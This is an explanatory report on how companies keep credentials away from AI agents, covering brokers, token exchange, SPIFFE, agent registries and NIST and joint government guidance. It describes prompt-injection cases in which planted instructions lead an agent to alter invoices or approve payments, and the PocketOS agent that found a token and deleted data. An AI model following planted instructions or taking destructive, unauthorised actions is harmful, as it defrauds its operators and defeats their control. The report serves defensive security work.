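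## Keeping credentials out of the agent's hands

Limits on an agent's tools don't help much if the agent also holds a key that works without those tools. A credential broker holds the credentials and makes the authenticated call for the agent, which never sees them. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026 (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026).

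### Where a credential can leak

The employee in the invoice example might paste the accounting password into the agent's chat window. Kenney and colleagues describe how copies of such a credential spread before the agent calls any service.

| Place | How the credential gets there | What can expose it later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user pastes it, or a developer writes it into the agent's standing instructions | The saved conversation, or a model reply that repeats it |
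| Memory | The agent saves the conversation for later tasks | A later session, possibly one that reads a planted instruction |
| Tool output | A tool returns a file or an error message that contains it | Any other tool or agent that receives the text |
| Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts | A developer stores it there for the agent's code | Any code the agent runs |
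| Generated code | The model writes it into a script | Anyone who can read the script |
| Logs | The platform records a request in full | Anyone who can search the logs |

Deleting the chat message removes only one of these copies, so the company should also replace the password.

Developers often deliberately store credentials where an agent can read them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables. *Caging the Agents*, a 2026 paper on a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in start-up scripts, project settings and configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

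### One call through a broker

With a broker, the invoice agent could read invoice 4127 as follows:

1. The agent names a connector, "accounting", and asks for the invoice. A connector is the broker's record of one outside service and the credential for it.
2. The broker identifies the agent, for example from a token that belongs to the current session.
3. It checks whether this agent may use the connector and whether the request goes to the address in the connector's record.
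4. It adds the password to the request and sends it to the accounting system.
5. The accounting system checks the password and returns the invoice.
6. The broker records the call and passes the invoice to the agent.

Corvic's version gives the agent's code a list of connector names and adds the credential outside the agent's process. Step 3 can check more than the address. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a broker that also checks each request against a fixed format and ties the agent's permission to one session, so a copy of the permission is useless in any other session. They have built a prototype, but their abstract gives only a plan for evaluating it, not results.

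Anthropic uses a broker in its hosted agent service. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an earlier design ran the model's code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker who planted an instruction only had to get the model to read its own settings. Anthropic considered narrowing the credentials' permissions, but decided that this meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. It now keeps OAuth tokens in a vault, and a proxy fetches them and makes calls for the agent.

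The agent's environment may still need a credential for the connection itself. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to leave a key there that can only connect the environment to OpenAI's service.

### Two experiments on Corvic's vault

Kenney and colleagues ran both experiments on 27 September 2026, inside the isolated environment where Corvic runs agents' code. Each experiment had access to one connector.

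| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | FRED, a source of economic data | GitHub |
| Search for the credential | Environment variables, 12 common file locations, folders for secrets | Environment variables, headers of the outgoing request |
| Calls to services that should not receive it | 3 echo services, 2 unrelated APIs | 2 echo services, 1 unrelated API |
| Search for a cloud identity | AWS and Google Cloud | None |
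| Call to the connected service | Failed | Succeeded |

An echo service returns whatever it receives, so it would have revealed a credential that the vault attached to the wrong request.

Kenney and colleagues set expected outcomes for 16 probes in advance, and all 16 results matched. Five probes tested whether the vault tied the credential to the right service, one tested whether an authorised call worked, and the other ten covered five more areas, with two probes each. None of the environment's 20 variables appeared to contain a secret, and none of the 12 file locations checked existed. The echo services returned no credential. OpenAI's API, one of the unrelated services, responded that the request had no authentication. Requests for a cloud identity timed out after six seconds.

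In the second experiment, GitHub accepted a call and returned the account's identity, even though the calling code contained no credential. This is the best evidence that the vault works as Corvic describes.

The FRED call failed because the connector was set to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the URL. Kenney and colleagues present this as a harmless configuration error, since nothing leaked. But it also weakens the first experiment, because FRED's reply showed only that the key was missing from the URL, not whether the vault had attached it at all. A vault that never attached the key would have passed the same echo tests. Kenney and colleagues include the successful GitHub call in the 16 passes but don't count the FRED call as a failure.

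The search for secrets relied on suspicious variable names and common token formats, so it could miss a key in an unfamiliar format. A company repeating the test could put a dummy key in the vault and search for its exact text.

All five researchers work for Corvic, which makes the vault. SiliconANGLE's *Corvic emerges from stealth* (2025) names two of them, Donald Nguyen and Gurbinder Gill, as co-founders, and the investor M Ventures lists them as chief technology officer and chief product officer. The researchers tested one configured product in their own account, and every request to an outside service was read-only, so the results don't show how the vault handles a request to delete or pay for something.

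The paper openly reports the failed call and gives a long list of what was not checked, including how the vault encrypts credentials, whether it keeps customers separate and whether its audit log is complete. It leaves tests of refused requests for future work. A broker would be a confused deputy if it let the invoice agent use the payroll agent's connector just by naming it. Neither experiment shows whether the vault would prevent this, because each used only the connector it had permission to use.

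### Exchanging a token for one that expires soon

A service issues a short-lived credential for a single task or session, and the credential then expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to get one. A program sends a token it already has to the identity service and receives a new one for a particular purpose.

Suppose the invoice agent needs to read the employee's mail, and the broker asks for the token at 09:00. The broker first authenticates itself. It then sends a subject token, which identifies the employee, and an actor token, which identifies the agent, and it names the mail service and the permission it wants. The identity service checks both tokens. The employee's token may also contain an entry called `may_act`, which names who is allowed to act for her. If everything is in order, the new token could contain these entries:

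| Entry | Value | What it tells the mail service |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The employee | Whose authority the caller is using |
| `act` | The invoice agent | Who is acting for her |
| `aud` | The mail service | Which service the token is for |
| `scope` | Read mail | What the caller may do |
| `exp` | 10:00 | When the token expires |

If the broker leaves out the actor token, it can get only an impersonation token, which names the employee and not the agent. The broker also has to limit the scope it requests. A single request for two permissions at three services covers all six combinations, even if the task needs only one.

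The identity service decides how long the new token lasts. One example in the standard uses 60 seconds. Another uses an hour, even though the two original tokens expire 50 seconds after the exchange. Cancelling the original tokens doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. If an administrator ends the employee's session at 09:05, the agent may still be able to read her mail until 10:00, unless the company has set up a way to pass on the cancellation.

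When one agent hands work to another, the identity service can record the earlier agent inside the `act` entry. The receiving service must base its access decision only on the current agent and the token's main entries, so the earlier names help investigators but don't restrict access. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, notes that different kinds of token still represent these relationships inconsistently, so a company with several identity services should check that its log searches recognise each version.

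A one-hour token that someone leaves in a file is useless the next day, which removes a common source of indirect reach. The short lifetime offers little protection while the token is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a 60-second token with the same permissions would have allowed it. A thief can also keep access for longer if the broker stores a refresh token beside the access token. Jones and colleagues expect identity services not to issue refresh tokens in most exchanges between temporary credentials, but allow them for work that continues after the user has left.

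### An identity without a stored secret

The broker in this example had to authenticate before it could exchange anything. If it used a password from a configuration file, the company would have replaced several stored secrets with a single one that gives access to everything the others did.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, gives each program a name, such as "billing/payments" within the company's own domain, and a signed document that proves its identity. The program requests the document through a local interface and needs no password or token.

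SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the SPIFFE standard, identifies the program making a request. A central server keeps a list of program names and the properties each program must have. A small helper program runs on every machine. On AWS, the helper sends the server an identity document that AWS issued for that machine, and the server checks it with AWS. When a program later requests its identity, the helper gets details about the program from the operating system, such as which user account it runs under and where its file is. If the details match an entry on the list, the helper gives the program a short-lived certificate and private key, which the program can replace automatically.

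An AI agent makes this check harder to set up well. If the list identifies the invoice agent only by its user account, any script the model writes and runs under that account gets the same identity. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of agents, because they start other programs whose behaviour their own safeguards don't monitor. The standard assumes something else keeps programs on the same machine from stealing each other's credentials. Running the model's code under a separate account or container makes that assumption more reasonable.

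SPIFFE provides authentication but not authorisation. HashiCorp, which sells a vault that can use these identities, gives the example of a payments program whose certificate identifies it but doesn't determine whether it may change a database's structure. SPIFFE also can't replace a password where the receiving system accepts nothing else, so an old accounting system of this kind would still need a broker that stores its password.

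### What changes in the credential map

A broker reduces the number of places the company has to search for credentials. If 20 agents each keep copies of the keys for five services, there are 100 copies to find and replace. With a broker, the vault could hold five keys, and each agent would need only a way to identify itself to the broker. The company would still need to review up to 100 combinations of agent and service.

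The map therefore needs an extra relation, "may use", that links each agent to its connectors. When the company works out an agent's reach, it should treat a connector as if the agent held the credential behind it. For the invoice agent with its original six permissions, the result would be:

| | Agent holds the credentials | Broker holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Service credentials the agent can read directly | 3 | 0 |
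| Permissions the agent can use | 6 | 6 |
| Database administrator's key in the archive | Readable | Still readable |

In the last row, the broker hides its own storage key from the agent but returns the archive file with the administrator's key inside. The agent could use that key to reach the database unless the company revokes the key, or forces all of the agent's outgoing calls through the broker and rejects any credential the agent supplies.

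A broker improves the logs more than it limits what the agent can reach. If it identifies the caller, it can record the agent, the connector and the request together, which fills in the agent column that the unmapped-credential rule needs. Kale's check for keys used from an unexpected address also becomes simpler, because every call with one of the vault's keys should come from the broker. But the service's own log may show the broker as the caller for every agent. An investigator then has to match the two logs, so the broker should record an identifier that also appears in the service's log.

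Some vaults give the agent's tool a temporary credential instead of calling the service for it. HashiCorp documents this arrangement for AI agents and says its product logs every request for a secret. That log shows who received the credential and when, but only the service's own log shows what they did with it.

### Harmful calls through the broker

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes token theft from the confused deputy problem. A broker is much better at preventing the first than the second. If a planted instruction leads the invoice agent to change £1,200 to £12,000, the broker will still add the correct password and the accounting system will accept the change. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a harmful call like this can appear in the log as a successful, authorised one.

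A broker needs to check the operation as well as the destination. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file, which a broker would have prevented. But if PocketOS had given the agent a connector with that token, the deletion would have gone to the same Railway API as an ordinary domain change, and a destination check would not have distinguished them. The broker would have needed limits on individual tool calls, like those AgenTRIM and PAuth apply.

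Kenney and colleagues score eight risks before and after the company introduces a vault. Each score is a likelihood rating multiplied by an impact rating, both from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Planted instructions in material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
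| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |

These scores are the researchers' own judgements. The experiments support the last two rows to some extent, but didn't measure any of the reductions. The drop from 25 to 12 for planted instructions seems generous, because the vault stops such an instruction from revealing a key but not from triggering a harmful call. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest running a benchmark such as AgentDojo against a system with a vault, which would replace the most doubtful score in the table with a measurement.

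They recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and a person's approval for payments, deletions, publication and bulk exports. They also want a fixed program, outside the model, to check each request. For the invoice agent, the company could give the broker a read-only accounting credential and another that can change invoices, and require approval before the broker uses the second for any increase of more than, say, £100.

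### One service that holds every key

Like Drift, a broker holds many credentials in one place, which makes it worth attacking. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored with it. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't show that the intruders copied or used every secret, but customers still had to replace their keys.

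An attacker can reach such a service through its software supply chain, as happened with LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different AI providers. Williams (2026) describes LiteLLM as a natural place for keys to accumulate. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, they stole cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords from the machines that installed them. Williams cites the security company Wiz, which saw the attackers start testing stolen credentials within as little as 24 hours.

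Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the theft didn't affect the official packaged version of the LiteLLM gateway or LiteLLM's cloud service, because their developers had fixed the exact versions of the packages they used. A company that runs its own broker can also fix its package versions and test each update before the broker installs it.

The broker's own code needs testing too. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up, but a proxy it had written itself failed.

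A broker failure can also stop work. If the broker is unavailable for 0.1% of a 30-day month, every agent that depends on it loses about 43 minutes. Keeping emergency copies of the keys on the agents' machines would avoid the interruption, but it would put credentials back on the machines the broker was meant to keep them off. A second broker is a better backup, although it gives attackers another copy of the vault to target.

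*Caging the Agents* instead puts a small proxy beside each agent, so a proxy failure stops only one agent. But each proxy holds the keys for all the outside services, so an intruder who breaks into one proxy gets every key. Giving each proxy only the keys its own agent needs would limit the loss. An invoice agent's proxy, for example, would not hold a GitHub token.

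## What governments recommend: the joint guidance and the NIST project

Government agencies now recommend many of the controls that security companies and researchers have proposed for agents. On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

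The agencies generally advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. It is doubtful that the invoice agent's work counts as low-risk, because the agent changes financial records. But the agencies describe controls for high-stakes actions, such as approval by several agents and a person, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

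The agencies list more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them, so a company has to decide for itself which to adopt first. They report no tests of these practices, and they write that current evaluation methods are too immature to validate agents' security reliably. The recommendations therefore rest on the agencies' judgement and on established practice for other software.

### The procurement agent

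The agencies illustrate the risks of excessive access with an invented organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alert, and the log looks normal because it lists every action under a trusted agent's name.

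| What went wrong | Advice that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The agent had broad access | Limit access to the exact resources, operations and periods the task needs |
| Nobody reviewed its permissions after launch | Check identity and permission at every request |
| Other agents trusted its output | Separate agents by function and control what passes between them |
| An attacker took over a tool | Allow only approved tools and versions, and verify them regularly |
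| The agent approved payments alone | Require a person's approval before high-impact actions |
| The log looked normal | Record tool use and compare several independent monitoring systems |

The agencies call this a confused deputy, since the attacker uses authority that the tool lacked. Narrowing the agent's access is the most important fix. If the policy still lets the agent approve any payment, checking every request will still let fraudulent payments through. A list of approved agents wouldn't help either, because this agent would be on it.

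### Identities, keys and checks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent uses. If ten agents share a key and one leaks it, the company has to interrupt all ten to replace it. Microsoft's Entra appears to follow this advice only partly, because agents under one blueprint have separate names but sign in through the blueprint's credential.

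For calls between agents and services, the agencies recommend mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides prove their identity with certificates before exchanging data. They say this ensures non-repudiation, meaning that the caller can't later deny having made a call, but that claim is too strong. Mutual TLS authenticates each side to the other during the connection, but it doesn't leave a signature on each message that an investigator could check afterwards. The agencies separately recommend signing commands, which would provide such a signature.

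High-impact actions should require a just-in-time credential, which the agent receives only when needed. The invoice agent could then read invoices with its ordinary credential but would have to request another one to change an amount. Before each such call, it would also have to prove again that it holds its private key.

Another invented case shows why the agencies want a check on every request. A customer support agent receives its permissions when it starts and stores the decision. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the stored decision while it calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. With a check on every request, each call would go through four steps:

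1. The agent asks to open a customer's account.
2. The account service sends the agent's identity, the operation and the customer's record number to a central policy decision point, a program that applies the organisation's access rules.
3. The decision point compares the request with the rules as they stand at that moment.
4. The account service carries out the call or refuses it.

If an administrator withdraws a permission, the change takes effect at the next call. But to prevent a harmful call, either the administrator has to notice that something is wrong or the rules have to be narrow enough to exclude the call from the start.

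The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This would detect an intruder's changes to the program but not prompt injection, which plants instructions in the text the model reads and leaves the code unchanged.

### Reconciling the registry

The agencies' "trusted registry" is the register of approved agents with one addition: it ties each agent's identity to the roles it may perform. They advise organisations to reconcile it periodically with the agents actually running, but they don't explain how, or how often. One workable procedure is:

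1. List the identifiers of all agents in the registry. Call this set R.
2. List the identifiers of all agents that have run since the last reconciliation, using the agent platforms, sign-in logs and any gateway. Call this set L.
3. Compare the two sets, and give every agent that appears in either one of three outcomes.

Suppose the registry contains 120 agents and 118 agents ran during the past week.

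| Outcome | In symbols | Agents | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and running | R ∩ L | 104 | Compare the agent's keys, roles and owner with its entry |
| Registered but absent | R \ L | 16 | Find out why, and suspend credentials that nobody needs at present |
| Running but unregistered | L \ R | 14 | Investigate it as an unapproved agent |

The totals differ by only two, but 30 agents need attention. A manager who compared only the totals would think the registry was almost perfect.

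Agents that are both registered and running also need checking. If one identity is active on two servers but its registry entry lists only one, somebody may have copied its key, or an engineer may have moved the agent without updating the registry. Comparing names alone would not reveal either problem.

An agent can be absent for different reasons. If the company has retired it, an administrator should cancel its credentials before closing the entry. Otherwise a credential may remain active with no record of it, like the forgotten prototype key that let intruders into Klue. If the agent works only at the end of the financial year, its owner can keep the entry and suspend the credentials until then. If all 12 agents on one platform disappear in the same week, the platform has most likely stopped sending its logs.

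Step 2 covers every agent that has run, because a snapshot of running agents would miss most short-lived ones. The agencies warn that agents may create sub-agents that operators can't always see. A daily snapshot has only about a 0.7% chance (10 minutes out of 1,440) of catching a sub-agent that exists for ten minutes. Registering each sub-agent by hand would be impractical, but a company could register the parent agent, the kinds of sub-agent it may create and how long each may last. This would fit the agencies' advice that any delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

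### Refusing whatever isn't registered

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the registry, rather than only raising an alert. An agent that someone built in an afternoon could then run but couldn't reach company systems. A key that an intruder added to an application wouldn't work until somebody registered it. Denying access also prevents harm before it occurs, which matters when a deletion can take nine seconds.

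Like the unmapped-credential rule, it does not stop a thief who uses a registered key, such as a stolen Drift token. The registry also has to record which agent may use which key, as the credential map does.

Refusal also depends on the receiving system checking the registry, and most outside services check credentials against their own records. A gateway for outgoing calls can check the registry instead, but it doesn't cover calls that bypass it or calls an agent makes in an employee's browser session.

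The cost of refusal depends on how complete the registry is, because each missing entry can stop someone's work. Suppose a job passes through five agents, and each has a 98% chance of being registered correctly. The chance that the whole job runs is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so nearly one job in ten would fail, although the registry is 98% complete. This assumes that omissions are independent. In practice they probably cluster, for instance because one department never received the registration form. Most jobs would then run normally, while that department's agents all stopped on the same morning.

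A failure of the registry itself would be worse. If services refuse every call they can't check, all agents stop. If they fall back on stored answers, they bring back the weakness in the customer support example. The agencies recommend both checking each request centrally and avoiding single points of failure, but they don't discuss the tension between the two. One compromise is to let services reuse an answer for up to 60 seconds when an agent only reads data, but never for a payment or a deletion. An agent could then keep reading for at most a minute after an administrator withdrew its access.

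### Moving from alerts to refusal

The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents in phases, giving them more access and independence as experience grows. They don't give a similar plan for introducing refusal, but a phased approach would suit that too.

| Stage | What happens to an unregistered agent or key | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Its calls succeed, and the log marks each one that refusal would have blocked | Someone has explained every marked call |
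| New arrivals | The company refuses those first seen after a set date and raises alerts on older ones | Builders routinely register agents before launch |
| Irreversible actions | The company also refuses payments, deletions and new credentials from older ones | A quarter-end passes without a wrongful refusal |
| All actions | The company refuses every call | |

Refusing new agents early is fairly safe because no established work depends on them yet. It also keeps the backlog from growing while the security team works through older agents. An agent that runs once a year is an exception because it will look new when it appears. Its owner should register it during the trial, even if it makes no calls then.

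The company also needs an emergency route for the last two stages. A manager on call might add an entry that expires after four hours, with a record of who approved it and why. Frequent emergencies would suggest that the registry is incomplete or that registration takes too long. Slow registration can defeat the whole control, because a builder who has to wait three weeks for approval may run the agent under her own login, where the system can't detect and refuse it.

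### NIST's concept paper

NIST, the American standards agency, is working on more practical instructions. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes the details so that others can copy them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project in February and invited comments until 2 April.

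The concept paper consists mostly of questions, several about problems that the joint guidance treats as settled. The agencies tell organisations to give each agent the minimum access for its task, but Booth and colleagues ask how to determine that minimum when the agent's actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. They also ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation.

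Another question is how to handle data that an agent combines. An employee might be allowed to see the salary range for each job grade and the grade of each colleague. If an agent joins the two lists for her, she learns roughly what everyone earns. Each request would pass an access check, so the company would need a rule about the combined answer.

The paper names six standards or groups of standards that the project might use.

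| Standard | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connect agents to tools and data in a consistent way |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens with limited permissions |
| OpenID Connect | Tell a service which user or agent has signed in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give a running agent an identity it can prove |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove agents' accounts across many systems |
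| Next Generation Access Control | Represent access rules as a graph and update them when events occur |

SCIM would be the most useful for reconciliation, because retiring an agent in the registry could trigger the removal of its accounts elsewhere. Next Generation Access Control resembles the Allows relation in a credential map. None of the six standards can find a key an engineer left in an old file, so a company that adopted them all would still need to scan for secrets.

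Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside organisations, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. They suggest office work, security analysis and software development as examples, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. It isn't clear whether the project would cover a supplier's agent such as Drift, which customers had approved but didn't run.

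### The comments and the project today

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The NCCoE has since posted a summary of these responses to the project's online resource hub.

In August, NIST published a blog post, *Back to the Future*, based on the comments and its discussions with industry. It describes five bad habits: people share their own credentials with agents, give them long-lived keys, grant access too broadly, run them under local user accounts, and rely too heavily on human approval. NIST argues that most of these are old problems that agents make worse, and that companies can fix much of the damage with existing standards.

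The six agencies' joint guidance calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, and for system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. NIST warns, however, that frequent requests lead people to approve without reading. The two positions are compatible if few actions need approval. A finance manager can look into each of three changes to bank details a week, but not each of 300 routine invoice corrections.

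NIST also points to newer specifications that could make access more precise. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission narrower than a scope, such as permission to edit invoice 4127 instead of all invoices. Transaction Tokens would carry the limits of the original request from one agent to the next. AuthZEN defines a common way for a service to query an outside policy decision point, which is needed to check every request as the agencies recommend. NIST presents some of this work as still developing.

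Companies made similar proposals in response to a separate NIST request about agent security. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Okta, Cloudflare and others wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials that services can revoke at machine speed. Okta has a commercial interest in this proposal, as it did in its advice after the Drift thefts. The Institute also found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

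On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

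The project has produced principles and a survey of problems, but no finished design that a company could copy. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments" and accepts feedback on a rolling basis. In September, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and deploy software, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. The planned final product is a practice guide with example systems and details of how the NCCoE built them.

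The project page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". Biometric Update attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to use the new term. The project still covers the same kinds of agent, but a search for NIST's work may need both terms.

### Advice and obligation

The joint guidance is advice that the agencies describe as general. They tell readers not to treat it as legal advice and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it. The concept paper is a draft for comment, and it leaves each organisation to assess its own risks.

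On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued another set of practices, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as voluntary. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though companies that use agents can apply them too. They include least-privilege access and a monitored gateway that allows connections only to listed addresses.

The October document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant action that nobody instructed. The PocketOS deletion appears to qualify. A payment caused by a planted instruction would not, because the definition of an instruction includes those from attackers. A company that uses this definition for its incident reports therefore needs a separate category for prompt injection.

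Neither the joint guidance nor the concept paper cites a law or audit standard that requires an inventory of agents or their credentials. Other rules may require one, depending on a company's country, industry and contracts. A general duty to list IT assets or review access could cover an agent's service account even if it doesn't mention agents, so the company should ask its lawyers and auditors whether any such duty applies.

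The inventory also helps a company respond when an agent is compromised. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants. They discussed how isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can still act through other connected services. The company then has to revoke the agent's credentials, which it can do quickly only if it knows which ones the agent holds. The workshop report stresses the need for detailed records of agents and identities in this kind of response.

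Workshop participants also called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. Such terms can make voluntary advice binding. For example, a company that connects a supplier's agent to its customer records could require the supplier to keep a registry of the tokens it holds and to report any stolen tokens within 24 hours.
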